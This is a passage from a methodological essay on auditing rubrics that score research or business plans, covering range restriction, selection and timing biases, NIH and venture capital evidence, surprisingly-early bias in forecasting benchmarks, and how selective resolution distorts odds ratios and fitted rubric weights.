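If the funder adopts the top 20%, k is 0.47 and the correlation among adopted plans is 0.26. An auditor who didn't correct for this selection would conclude that the rubric explains about 7% of the variance in outcomes, when it explains 25% across all plans.

Thorndike's correction, named after the psychologist Robert L. Thorndike, runs the calculation backwards. It multiplies by u, the standard deviation of all scores divided by that of the adopted plans' scores:

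corrected correlation = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here r is the correlation among adopted plans. With r = 0.26 and u = 1/0.47 = 2.14, the result is 0.50 again.

The formula works because selection on the score alone doesn't change the slope of the line relating expected outcome to score, or how widely outcomes scatter around that line. It assumes that the line stays straight and the scatter stays the same below the funder's cutoff, where there are few or no outcomes to check against. It also requires the standard deviation of all scores, which an auditor has to guess unless the scores of rejected plans are available to calculate it.

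Personnel psychologists use the same correction to estimate how well a hiring test would work on all applicants, and they disagree about how often to apply it. Those who favour correcting more often argue that leaving a correlation uncorrected amounts to assuming that the employees in the study are as varied as the applicants were. Critics object that analysts often have to borrow u from other studies, and a borrowed value can be far too large if nobody used the test to select these employees.

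The corrected correlation depends heavily on u. If an auditor assumes that u is 2.14 when it is really 1.3, the correction raises an observed correlation of 0.26 to 0.50 instead of 0.33. Even with the right u, the correction magnifies chance error. With 100 adopted plans, the 95% interval around 0.26 is 0.07 to 0.43 before correction and 0.14 to 0.72 after. A cautious auditor would report both the observed and corrected correlations, along with u and where it came from.

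### Unrecorded reasons for adoption

Funders rarely go by the score alone. They talk to applicants, know who has done good work before, and sometimes hear about early results that aren't in the plan. A low-scoring plan needs something else in its favour to get adopted.

Suppose a funder receives 500 high-scoring plans and 500 low-scoring ones. In each group, half the applicants have promising pilot results that they mention only in conversation. The chances of success are:

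| | Pilot results | No pilot results | All plans in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Low score | 70% | 30% | 50% |

High-scoring plans succeed ten percentage points more often than low-scoring ones, whether or not the applicant has pilot results. The funder adopts every high-scoring plan, but adopts low-scoring plans only if the applicant has pilot results. Among adopted plans, the success rate is therefore 60% for high scores and 70% for low scores. The odds ratio would be 1.5 if every plan were adopted, but it is 0.64 among adopted plans, so the rubric looks harmful although it is mildly useful.

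Thorndike's correction can't fix this. It makes a correlation larger without changing its sign, so it would make a misleading negative correlation more negative. Comparing plans with the same score doesn't help either, because the 250 unadopted low-scoring plans would have succeeded only 30% of the time, compared with 70% for the adopted ones. If the funder had recorded which plans had pilot results, the auditor could have compared those plans with each other and found the ten-point advantage, at least within that group.

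Unrecorded information can also make a rubric look too good. Suppose the funder talks only to high-scoring applicants, adopts the plans of those with pilot results, and picks a few low-scoring plans by lottery. Among adopted plans, 80% of the high-scoring ones and 50% of the low-scoring ones succeed, so the ten-point advantage looks like 30 points. An auditor therefore needs to know how the funder made its decisions before guessing the direction of the bias.

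Schubert and colleagues found what looks like a reversal of this kind in medical AI. They studied models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to detect dangerous shortages of blood to the heart. Confirming the diagnosis requires catheterization, in which doctors thread a tube into the heart's arteries. At the American hospital that supplied the data, 2,157 emergency patients had catheterization within ten days, and 42,671 had neither catheterization nor a stress test.

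The team trained three models on the catheterized patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery. The models' AUCs for these patients were between 0.740 and 0.770. Untested patients had no catheterization results, so the team checked which of them had a major cardiac event within 30 days. The AUCs for this group were between 0.381 and 0.478, so patients with higher predicted risk tended to have fewer events.

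Schubert and colleagues propose an explanation based on the fact that some heart disease barely shows on an ECG. A patient with a normal-looking ECG usually gets catheterized only if something else worries the doctor, such as symptoms or a blood test. Tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore unusually likely to have disease, and a model trained on them learns to associate a normal ECG with disease, which is wrong for untested patients.

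In their simulation of fully targeted testing, a patient with the most normal-looking ECG had an 81.5% chance of being tested if they had disease that doesn't show on the ECG, and a 13.5% chance if they didn't. For a patient with the most abnormal ECG, the chance was 90% either way. When 70% of all disease was invisible on the ECG, a model that estimated risk perfectly among tested patients had an AUC of only 0.38 among the untested. Neither selective testing nor invisible disease produced the reversal on its own.

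The hospital comparison is harder to interpret because both the patients and the outcome changed. Some people have cardiac events for reasons other than missed disease, and doctors may have spared the frailest patients an invasive procedure. But another model did much better on the same untested patients and 30-day events. That model, which had learned to detect completely blocked arteries, had an AUC of 0.709. Such blockages tend to show on an ECG. A model for unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUC of 0.310. Both models were trained on a Chinese dataset in which every patient had undergone catheterization, so the difference probably has more to do with what each model learned to detect.

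Much like a model given only the ECG, a rubric that scores only the text of a plan has no information about the team's skill or unpublished pilot results, which affect both adoption and success. This is a reason to choose an outcome that depends mainly on the plan's contents. Whether a method beat its competitors in an experiment is probably a better choice than whether the team eventually published a paper.

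### Scores that influence outcomes

A score can also change a plan's outcome. Suppose 100 plans score 0.9 and another 100 score 0.6, and every plan has a 50% chance of success on a standard budget. The funder adopts all 200 but gives the high-scoring ones twice as much money, which raises their chance to 65%. An auditor would find success rates of 65% and 50% and credit the rubric with predicting success, although its scores contained no information about the plans' quality. Correcting for missing outcomes would not remove this error, because all 200 outcomes are known.

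Scores can affect people's willingness to continue as well as their budgets. Howell, an economist at New York University, studied new ventures that lost in competitions, some of which told the losers their rank and some of which didn't. Howell compared low-ranked losers with higher-ranked losers in both kinds of competition. Founders who learned that they had ranked low were about 13% more likely to abandon the venture. If a low rank only reflected a weak venture, knowing about it shouldn't have made a difference. The increase is about 26% in another draft of the paper, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but both drafts report an increase.

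Some low-ranked ventures closed when their founders heard the score. Closing may well be the right decision for a weak venture, but it complicates an audit that counts survival as success.

The influence can also run in the other direction. If a reviewer spots a flaw, the applicant fixes it and the project succeeds, the audit pairs a low score with a success. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, raise this problem for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its institutes negotiate with applicants to address the issues that reviewers identify, so the score applies to an earlier version of the plan than the one that produced the outcome.

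In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that an institution should treat predictions it acts on as interventions and measure their effects on outcomes. Their examples include systems that warn colleges about students at risk of dropping out. If a warning leads an adviser to help a student and the student graduates, the prediction looks like a false alarm even though the warning served its purpose.

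An auditor of a plan rubric should find out who saw the score before the work ended, what budget each plan received, and whether anyone revised the plan after grading. If the team never saw the score and budgets did not depend on it, much of this problem goes away. If someone revised the plan, the auditor can have the final version graded.

### NIH review scores and later research output

NIH has scored large numbers of research plans for decades, so it is a natural place to look for these effects. A panel of experts reviews each application, and NIH converts the panel's score into a percentile rank, with lower numbers for better applications. It then funds applications roughly in that order until the money runs out.

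The largest analysis covered more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. It compared grants that the same panel reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, career stage and institution. According to the summary in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a score one standard deviation worse (about ten percentile points) was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents.

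*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reached a much more negative conclusion from the same data. It included only the 102,740 grants with percentiles of 20 or better, because by then NIH seldom funded anything worse. Among those grants, the AUC for identifying the ones with above-median citations was 0.54, and the percentile explained about 1% of the variance in citations. Grants in the top two percentiles earned more citations than the rest, but 334 (17%) of the 1,987 grants with a perfect percentile of 0 earned none.

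The two analyses conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In Fang and colleagues' data, each additional percentile point was associated with 9.6 fewer citations. The standard deviation of the percentiles was about 5.6 points, so a percentile one standard deviation lower was associated with about 54 more citations. Grants averaged roughly 290 citations, which makes that a worthwhile gain for an agency that funds thousands of grants. But citation counts differed by about 600 between grants for reasons unrelated to the score, so the percentile is a very weak predictor of any single grant's citations.

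Range restriction accounts for some of the weakness, but whether to correct for it depends on the question. Fang and colleagues wanted to know whether reviewers can rank applications that are already good enough to fund, and suggested that NIH might choose among the top 20% by lottery. The weak, uncorrected result within the top 20% is the relevant one for that decision. Someone deciding whether to abolish peer review altogether would need to know how the other 80% of applications would have turned out.

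Thorndike's correction gives a very uncertain answer to that broader question. The correlation among the 102,740 grants is about 0.09. If the percentile itself is the score, the corrected correlation is 0.42, because the percentile's standard deviation is 28.9 among all applications and 5.6 among these grants. If the percentile instead ranks applications on an underlying bell-shaped score, and the correlation on that scale is also about 0.09, the corrected correlation is 0.19.

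The higher figure is hard to believe because it requires grants to keep losing 9.6 citations with every percentile point, which would take the average below zero before the 50th percentile. The lower figure is more plausible, but it still depends on how rejected applications would have performed, and the data contain no outcomes for them.

NIH doesn't follow the ranking strictly, either. Fang and colleagues cite a US government report that 13% of these grants in fiscal years 2003 to 2007 went to applications that scored worse than the cutoff. Lindner and Nakamura found that such exceptions aren't chosen at random and differ from other applications with similar scores. If officials picked them for strengths that the scores didn't reflect, the exceptions would make peer review look less accurate than it is.

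But Fang and colleagues point out that the exceptions also tended to receive their money late in the year and often had their budgets cut, which would make peer review look more accurate. Better-scored NIH grants have generally had larger budgets, and the link between score and highly cited papers disappeared when researchers counted those papers per million dollars. These biases have opposite effects, and it isn't clear which is larger.

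Fame is another possible explanation, at least for the top scores. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests that being well known may bring scientists both better scores and more citations. The original analysis adjusted for past publications and institution, so obvious differences in reputation can't explain its whole result, but those adjustments would not capture everything a panel knows about an applicant.

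Together, the NIH studies are fairly good evidence that review scores predict later citations to some degree, even among funded grants. They are much weaker evidence about how many good plans the panels rejected.

### Investors' scores for new businesses

Investors in new companies reject a much larger share of the plans they see. The average venture capital firm considers 200 ventures and invests in four, according to figures that Lyonnet and Stern (2025) cite. If a firm invested only in the top 2% by score, a true correlation of 0.50 between score and outcome would shrink to 0.19 among the companies it backed.

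A company that venture capitalists reject often goes ahead anyway, unlike a project that is denied a grant. French tax records cover all new firms, and Stern (2025) describes linking them to a survey of founders to see how firms perform whether or not they receive venture capital. The prediction algorithm uses 48 survey questions about founders and firms, and one of its target outcomes is a firm's revenue at age five.

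The records supply the missing revenue figures, but they don't show how a rejected firm would have done with an investor's money and advice. A firm with modest revenue after five years may have been a poor prospect, or a good one that ran short of cash. The records are enough if Y is how well a firm does on its own, but if Y is how well it would do with backing, the outcome is still missing for every firm that no investor backed.

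Jang and Kaplan, in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, come closer to testing a rubric. They studied a venture capital investor that scored deals on team, market, product and likely exit (how investors would eventually get their money back). The companies the investor backed did best, those it scored but turned down did worse, and those it never scored did worst. Even among the backed companies, only 32% raised more than $10 million in venture funding and 13% more than $25 million.

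The success of the backed companies is weak evidence of good judgement, because the investor's money may have helped them. The comparison between the two groups it didn't back is more convincing. Companies that the investor scored but didn't back did better than those it passed over at once, which suggests some ability to spot promising companies at first glance. However, other investors may have heard about its interest and taken it as a recommendation.

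Of the individual scores, the team score best explained which companies raised at least $1 million, but it didn't explain larger rounds or long-term success. The market and product scores better explained rounds above $10 million and later outcomes. Jang and Kaplan interpret this as a sign that investors give too much weight to the team when they first decide.

That interpretation is reasonable, and because the scored deals include ones the investor rejected, range restriction is less of a concern than if they included only backed companies. The result also shows why it is risky to audit a rubric against an early milestone. Raising a first $1 million depends heavily on whether investors like the team, so a team score can predict it well without predicting whether the business will work.

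## When some outcomes resolve earlier than others

An audit can go wrong even if a funder carries out every plan it receives and every outcome eventually becomes known. Some plans will still be running on the audit date, and how quickly a plan finishes often depends on whether it succeeds.

### Why timing carries information about the outcome

Sometimes the wording of a goal determines which outcome can be known early. The question "Will X happen by the end of 2030?" can resolve as yes as soon as X happens, but it can't resolve as no until 2030 is over. The same is true of a plan to build a working prototype by the end of 2030. A plan to run a reactor for five years without a shutdown is the opposite, since it can fail on any day but succeed only on the last.

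For other plans, one outcome only tends to resolve earlier. Many projects that fail do so quickly, while success takes longer to establish. A research team may learn within a week that its method doesn't run, but need months of experiments to show that it beats the alternatives. In other cases, the early results look good. A new teaching method might raise marks in the first term, while everyone is enthusiastic, and make no difference by the third year. An auditor who recorded a success after the first term would have to correct the entry later.

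In all these cases, how long an outcome stays unknown depends on what the outcome is, so the outcomes still unknown on the audit date are, in Rubin's terms, missing not at random. The auditor will learn them by waiting, though, unlike results that nobody ever reports.

### The surprisingly-early bias

For example, a forecaster might be given 1,000 questions on January 1, 2026, each asking whether a different event will happen by the end of 2030. Every event has a 30% chance of happening, spread evenly over the five years, and the forecaster correctly says 30% for each. By the end of 2026, about 60 of the events have happened. Only those questions have resolved, all of them to yes. Someone auditing the resolved questions would find that events with a 30% forecast happened 100% of the time.

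A real audit would also include shorter questions, which make the problem harder to see. Suppose the audit includes another 1,000 questions, also with a 30% chance of yes each, but with a deadline at the end of 2026. At that point, 360 of the 1,060 resolved questions (34%) have resolved yes. Although the forecasts are perfect throughout, the share rises to 540 of 1,240 (44%) at the end of 2029. One year later, every question has resolved, and the share is 600 of 2,000, or exactly 30%.

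Lehmann (2025) named this effect in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* and demonstrated it by simulating 100,000 events. The simulated forecaster knew the exact probability that each event would happen by its deadline. Lehmann checked the forecasts at ten audit dates. At the first nine, events happened more often than forecast. The forecasts matched the frequencies only at the tenth, when every deadline had passed.

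Lehmann then looked at real forecasts from the forecasting website Metaculus. The data covered 435,259 forecasts by 12,795 people on 2,018 yes-or-no events whose outcomes were all known in August 2024. For 35 of these events (1.7%), the scheduled resolution date was then still in the future. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 11, 2026, which they did in 2021. Including the 35 events raised how often events happened at a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points, which visibly shifted the calibration curve.

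Adding these 35 can only raise the frequency, because Lehmann treats them all as events that happened before their deadlines. If every event had the same number of forecasts, 35 events out of 2,018 could raise the overall frequency by at most 1.7 points. The bias on Metaculus is small because few of the resolved questions had distant deadlines. In an audit of plans one year after scoring, the share of resolved outcomes with distant deadlines could easily be much larger.

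Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, classified 2,005 Metaculus questions by hand. They found 798 that could resolve early only as yes, 197 that could resolve early only as no, and 775 with a fixed date, such as an election. The remaining 235 were ambiguous or could resolve early either way. So early resolutions on Metaculus should mostly be yes, but an auditor of plans would have to check whether the same is true for each kind of plan.

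Hoga and Lehmann also found that early resolution may change the forecasts themselves. Metaculus awards points as soon as a question resolves, so a forecaster who prefers quick rewards has a reason to exaggerate the chance of an event that could happen early. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, including a 20% chance of happening early, and the forecaster values an early reward 50% more than a late one. Under the Brier score, the forecaster maximizes their expected reward by forecasting 54.5% rather than 50%.

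The records of 202 forecasters fit this prediction. When they gave a 25% chance, 23.2% of fixed-date events happened, but only 17.1% of events that could happen at any time before a deadline. The pattern held when Hoga and Lehmann adjusted for topic and compared each forecaster's own forecasts of both kinds. Impatience may not be the whole explanation, since people might overestimate how much will change before a deadline. Either way, the deadline forecasts were too high, while the surprisingly-early bias makes forecasts look too low. An audit that included questions with future deadlines would therefore hide some of the overestimation.

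### Selecting by scheduled date

Lehmann's remedy is to include an event only if its scheduled resolution date came before the day of data collection. The rule excludes an event that resolved early if its scheduled date hasn't passed, even though its outcome is known. In the example with 2,000 questions, an audit at the end of 2026 would drop the 60 questions that resolved early and keep the 1,000 with a 2026 deadline, of which 30% resolved as yes. The rule works because the schedule is set before the outcome occurs, so the outcome can't affect which questions the audit includes.

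The rule can require waiting decades. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published the chances of earthquakes in California over the following 30 years. In 2019 the Ridgecrest earthquakes reached magnitude 7.1 in an area where the forecast 30-year chance of one above 6.7 was below 10%. Lehmann argues that nobody can fairly judge these forecasts before 2038 without an extra assumption, such as that the risk is the same every year. If the survey had published a probability for each year, anyone could have compared the forecasts with the record at any time.

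Many tests of AI forecasters use only questions that have already resolved. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested three language models on 568 Metaculus questions that resolved between January 2019 and December 2025. All three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If the set includes questions that resolved early as yes, the true overestimate is larger.

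Even a careful recent benchmark contains some of these questions. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) has 287 questions posed as of July 1, 2026, with deadlines up to 184 days later. All of them had resolved by September 17, day 78. Its example of a question from Polymarket, a prediction market, is "Will GPT-6 be released by September 30, 2026?" The benchmark included Polymarket questions only if they had resolved by September 16, so this one could qualify only if the answer was yes. Wang, Wang and Deng also left out seven of their own questions that had not resolved. An earlier set included deadlines as late as the start of 2028, 671 days after March 1, 2026.

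One way to avoid the problem is to write questions that all fall due before the audit. For a forecasting tournament, *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) instructed a language model to write questions that would resolve between October 15 and the end of 2025, each with a source that could settle it on December 31. Chai and colleagues trained their forecasters on questions that a model wrote to fall due three to seven days after the forecast, along with prediction-market questions. Short deadlines bring quick feedback without favouring early yes answers, but skill at forecasting a week ahead may not carry over to forecasts a year out.

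Another approach is to train on unresolved questions, using an estimate in place of the missing outcome. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) used Polymarket prices as the estimates for the 512 markets with the most trading, and found that this worked better than training on questions that had already resolved. This resembles a hybrid reward, with a market price in place of the rubric score. But few plans have a market, and a price is also a judgement that may be wrong in the same way as the score.

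An auditor applying the scheduled-date rule to plans needs a due date for each plan, recorded when the plan is scored. If teams can move the date after work starts, those with failing projects may keep postponing it, so that the projects never enter the audit. The rule also leaves out plans with long schedules at first, so an audit after one year tests the rubric only on plans due within that year. The rule doesn't help when nobody records a plan's results.

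### Working out the answer from the audit date

Early resolution can also reveal a question's answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026. If a test takes place in 2025 and includes only resolved questions, a model can use those two facts to infer that the answer is no, without any information about her health.

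Paleka and colleagues looked for such questions in published test sets. Halawi and colleagues selected questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including one about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions in that set had resolved early and needed no forecasting, compared with at least 10% in a set by Tao and colleagues. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been verified by the time of the test. For questions with a deadline, this amounts to the scheduled-date rule.

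A language model that scores old plans could use the same clue. If it is told that every plan in the set has resolved by 2026, it can infer that a plan to reach a goal by 2035 either succeeded early or was abandoned. If the auditor also excluded abandoned plans, the model could infer that the plan succeeded. Scores recorded before anyone selected the resolved plans don't have this problem.

Writing questions after the event causes a related problem, because news reports cover things that happened more than things that didn't. One set built from news articles asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit, which hardly anyone would think to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on such yes-or-no questions, without giving it any articles. It answered more than 80% of them correctly, compared with 55% for questions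 from Metaculus and 50% for guessing. Plans reconstructed from published papers carry a similar risk, since the details included in the paper may reveal that the project worked.

Paleka and colleagues don't claim to have shown that these faults inflated any published result. They note that easy questions may leave the ranking of forecasters unchanged if all forecasters benefit equally. By the same logic, two rubrics tested on the same resolved plans may be ranked correctly even if both look better than they are. This reasoning fails if one rubric contains items related to how quickly a plan resolves, such as whether the plan is simple to carry out.

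### What happens when failures resolve first

Besides shifting the average, early resolution can exaggerate or reverse the apparent link between score and success, or leave it intact. Suppose a rubric scores 500 of 1,000 plans high and the other 500 low. If all of them ran to the end, 300 of the high-scored plans (60%) and 200 of the low-scored plans (40%) would succeed. The odds of success are 300/200 = 1.5 for high scores and 200/300 = 0.67 for low scores, so the true odds ratio is 2.25.

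Suppose that failures become known sooner than successes. By the audit date, 80% of failures and 20% of successes have resolved, whatever their score. The auditor sees 60 successes and 160 failures among high-scored plans, and 40 successes and 240 failures among low-scored ones. The second column of figures in the table shows the result. Each of the next two columns changes only one of the four resolution rates.

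| | All 1,000 plans | Failures resolve first | Same, but only 40% of high-scored failures resolve | Same, but only 5% of high-scored successes resolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved plans | 1,000 | 500 | 420 | 455 |
| Success rate, high score | 60% | 27% | 43% | 9% |
| Success rate, low score | 40% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Odds ratio | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 0.56 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 |

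When failures simply resolve first, both success rates are far too low and the correlation between score and success falls from 0.20 to 0.16, but the odds ratio and the AUC are exactly right. An auditor can therefore estimate a rubric's discrimination well and its calibration very badly. By contrast, when a funder adopted plans by score alone, the success rates were right and the AUC was wrong.

The other two columns are more worrying. High-scored failures might resolve slowly because teams with well-made plans take longer to give up. The auditor would then count too few of these failures, and the rubric's odds ratio would appear to be twice its true value. High-scored successes might resolve slowly because the rubric rewards ambition, and ambitious plans take years to pay off. The rubric would then look harmful, even though the rubric and the plans have not changed.

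### The rule for the odds ratio

A short derivation explains all these figures. Let n₁₁ be the number of high-scored plans that succeed, n₁₀ the number of high-scored plans that fail, n₀₁ the number of low-scored plans that succeed and n₀₀ the number of low-scored plans that fail. The first digit stands for the score and the second for the outcome. Then:

true odds ratio = (n₁₁ × n₀₀) / (n₁₀ × n₀₁)

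Let r, with the same digits, be the resolution rate in each of the four groups. The auditor sees r₁₁n₁₁ high-scored successes instead of n₁₁, and likewise for the other groups. Substituting these numbers and separating the rates from the counts gives:

observed odds ratio = true odds ratio × (r₁₁ × r₀₀) / (r₁₀ × r₀₁)

If 80% of failures and 20% of successes have resolved, regardless of score, the factor is (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.2) = 1. If only 40% of high-scored failures have resolved and the other rates stay the same, the factor is (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.2) = 2. If instead only 5% of high-scored successes have resolved, the factor is (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.25, which reduces 2.25 to 0.56.

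The same rule applies to adoption. In the earlier example with unrecorded pilot results, the funder adopted all high-scored plans, 70% of the low-scored plans that would succeed, and 30% of the low-scored plans that would fail. The factor is (1 × 0.3) / (1 × 0.7) = 0.43, and multiplying the true odds ratio of 1.5 by it gives the observed 0.64.

The factor equals 1 when the ratio between the resolution rates of successes and failures is the same for high-scored and low-scored plans. Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter (2015), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression*, prove a more general version that also allows for other recorded variables. The odds ratio is unchanged if resolution depends only on the score, only on the outcome, or on both through separate factors that multiply. For example, it stays the same if high-scored plans resolve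 half as often as low-scored ones with the same outcome, and successes resolve a quarter as often as failures with the same score. It is distorted when the effect of the outcome on resolution differs between high and low scores.

This is a special property of the odds ratio. *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* explains that missingness depending on the outcome generally biases the slope of an ordinary linear regression, even when it does not bias the odds ratio. An auditor who expects failures to resolve first therefore has good reason to report an odds ratio alongside the correlation.

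The property can also fail when success is defined by a cutoff on a graded result. *Complete case logistic regression with a dichotomised continuous outcome* shows that the odds ratio becomes biased if the chance of observing a result depends on its grade and not just on which side of the cutoff it falls. Suppose a plan succeeds if it cuts costs by 10%. A plan that doubles costs will stop within weeks, while one that cuts them by 8% may run to the end. If high-scored plans that fail tend to be near misses, they will resolve more slowly than other failures, and the rubric will look better than it is. The bias is very small when the grade only weakly affects whether a result becomes known.

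Without the missing outcomes, auditors can't calculate the factor by which early resolution distorts the odds ratio. They can compare the resolution rates of high-scored and low-scored plans, but these rates are a poor guide to the distortion. If 60% of high-scored and 40% of low-scored plans succeed, and 20% of successes and 80% of failures have resolved in each group, then 44% of high-scored and 56% of low-scored plans have resolved. The odds ratio among resolved plans is still correct, at 2.25. If 40% of high-scored successes had resolved instead of 20%, the resolution rate would be a reassuring 56% in both groups, but the odds ratio would be 4.5, twice the correct value.

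Epidemiologists who face the same problem try several plausible rates. Bokern, Rentsch and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies*, compared two kinds of inhaler among 240 hospital patients with lung disease and COVID-19. They knew from death records who had died outside hospital, but nobody had counted the severely ill people who recovered at home. Under four assumptions about the death rates of patients outside hospital, the odds ratio for death ranged from 0.81 to 1.28, compared with 1.07 among the hospital patients before adjustment.

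A complete reversal requires strong selection. To reverse a true odds ratio of 2.25, the factor has to fall below 1/2.25, or 0.44. *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias* describes a health survey in which the odds ratio was 0.76 among participants who agreed to have their records linked and 0.69 among all participants. The paper considers the participation patterns needed for a reversal unlikely. Early audits of plans are more exposed to reversal than surveys of this kind, because resolution rates near 5% are common when most of the work is unfinished.

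### How measured validity drifts with the audit date

The factor changes over time because resolution rates rise. Suppose the same 1,000 plans start on one day, failures resolve at the same pace whatever their score, and successes take longer, especially among the more ambitious high-scored plans. The first three rows of the table are assumptions, and the rest follow from them.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 |
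|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures resolved | 50% | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| Low-scored successes resolved | 20% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| High-scored successes resolved | 5% | 25% | 80% | 100% |
| Observed success rate, high score | 13% | 32% | 56% | 60% |
| Observed success rate, low score | 21% | 29% | 39% | 40% |
| Observed odds ratio | 0.56 | 1.13 | 2.0 | 2.25 |

After one year the rubric looks harmful, after two years nearly useless, and after four years about as good as it really is. Failures resolve at the same rate for both scores, so their rates cancel out of the factor. The drift comes entirely from the difference in how fast high-scored and low-scored successes resolve. A developer who dropped the rubric after the first audit, or used that audit to refit its weights, would be responding to the audit's timing rather than the rubric's quality.

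If high-scored failures took longest to resolve, the drift would reverse, and the rubric would look excellent at first and then seem to get worse. People might blame the grader or a change in the field. Before accepting either explanation, an auditor can rerun the audit on the same plans using only the outcomes known at earlier dates. If the odds ratio moves steadily while the plans and scores stay fixed, timing is a likely cause, although with few resolved plans the movement may be chance. A stable odds ratio is weaker evidence against a timing effect, since the factor can stay away from 1 for years.

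Adding new plans makes the drift harder to recognise. A programme that scores 200 plans every month always has many recent plans whose only outcomes so far are early ones. The audit can therefore stay biased indefinitely, even though every plan eventually resolves.

### Why counting unresolved plans as failures doesn't help

Treating every plan that hasn't succeeded yet as a failure avoids missing outcomes, but it can bias the odds ratio. In the case where failures simply resolve first, it gives 60 successes out of 500 high-scored plans (12%) and 40 out of 500 low-scored plans (8%). The odds ratio is then (60 × 460) / (440 × 40), or 1.57, whereas dropping the unresolved plans would have given the correct value of 2.25.

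Counting unresolved plans as failures does preserve the ratio of the success rates. High-scored plans are 1.5 times as likely to succeed as low-scored ones, and the measured rates of 12% and 8% have the same ratio. This holds as long as successes resolve at the same rate for both scores, even if failures don't, so the method would also help when high-scored failures resolve slowly. But when only 5% of high-scored successes have resolved, the measured success rates become 3% for high-scored plans and 8% for low-scored ones, and the odds ratio falls to 0.36, which is even further from the true value than the 0.56 from resolved plans alone.

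Lehmann makes the same point about the California earthquakes. An earthquake that hasn't happened yet may still happen before 2038, so recording it as a miss would wrongly make a 30-year forecast look too high. Comparing plans with different deadlines adds another distortion. Counting unfinished plans as failures will make a rubric that favours quick plans look accurate, because slower plans have had less of the time they need.

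A sounder option is to define Y from the start as success within a fixed time, such as two years, and to include only plans that started at least two years ago. A plan that hasn't succeeded by then counts as a failure, and every plan has had the same amount of time. In the example with drift, 15% of high-scored plans and 20% of low-scored plans succeed within two years, so the rubric really is a bad guide to two-year success, even though it is a good guide to eventual success. An auditor who cares about eventual success has to wait longer or model the time to resolution, which requires assumptions about the plans still running.

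## How selected outcomes distort the rubric weights

Goel and colleagues gave each of a goal's ten rubric items the same weight. A developer with enough resolved outcomes might instead fit the weights to them, so that an item counts for more if plans that pass it succeed more often. The weights will then depend on which outcomes have resolved as well as on which plans succeed. An item can get a high weight because it makes success quicker to confirm, even if it doesn't make success more likely.

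### How regression sets the weights

When every outcome is a success or a failure, the usual method is logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds of success as a weighted total of the marks:

log(odds of success) = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

Here b sets the odds for a plan that fails every item. A computer finds the values of b and the weights that best fit the resolved outcomes. For pass/fail items, each weight is the natural logarithm of an odds ratio. A weight of 0.69 corresponds to an odds ratio of 2, so a plan that passes the item has twice the odds of success of a plan that fails it but has the same marks on every other item. A weight of 0 means the item makes no difference to the odds.

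The odds-ratio rule for early resolution carries over to each of these weights. Among plans with one particular set of marks, let r₁ be the share of successes that have resolved and r₀ the share of failures. If r₁/r₀ is the same for every set of marks, only b is wrong. But if passing an item changes r₁/r₀, the regression can't separate that change from an effect on success, and the weight absorbs both:

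fitted weight = true weight + change in log(r₁/r₀) from passing the item

This is exact if the item multiplies r₁/r₀ by the same factor regardless of how the plan scores on the other items. Otherwise the factor varies with those scores, and the fitted weight is a compromise between its different values.

Selective resolution usually distorts only the weight of the item that affects which plans resolve. Bartlett and colleagues show that if resolution depends on the outcome and one variable in the regression, the other variables still get the right weights in large samples. This holds only if the regression includes that variable. If ambitious successes resolve slowly and the rubric has no item for ambition, part of the error will go into the weight of any item that ambitious plans tend to pass.

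Ordinary linear regression is a riskier way to fit the weights because its slopes are generally biased even when resolution depends only on the outcome. According to *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses*, the exception in this case is that an item with no real association with the outcome keeps a linear weight of zero.

### An example with 1,600 plans

Suppose a rubric marks whether a plan has early milestones (item A) and whether it aims at a long-run payoff (item B). Each of the four combinations of marks has 400 plans. Early milestones have no effect on success, but plans that aim at a long-run payoff succeed 50% of the time, compared with 25% for plans that don't.

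By the audit date, 80% of failures have resolved in every group. Successes resolve faster in plans with early milestones and much more slowly in plans with a long-run payoff.

| | Neither item | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| True success rate | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of successes resolved | 40% | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| Resolved successes | 40 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
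| Resolved failures | 240 | 240 | 160 | 160 |
| Observed success rate | 14.3% | 25% | 11.1% | 20% |

The observed odds of success are 40/240 for plans with neither item, 80/240 for plans with only A, and 20/160 for plans with only B. These give odds ratios of 2.0 for A and 0.75 for B. Comparing the other pairs of groups gives the same ratios, so a logistic regression on the 980 resolved plans will produce them too. The true odds ratios are 1 for A and 3 for B.

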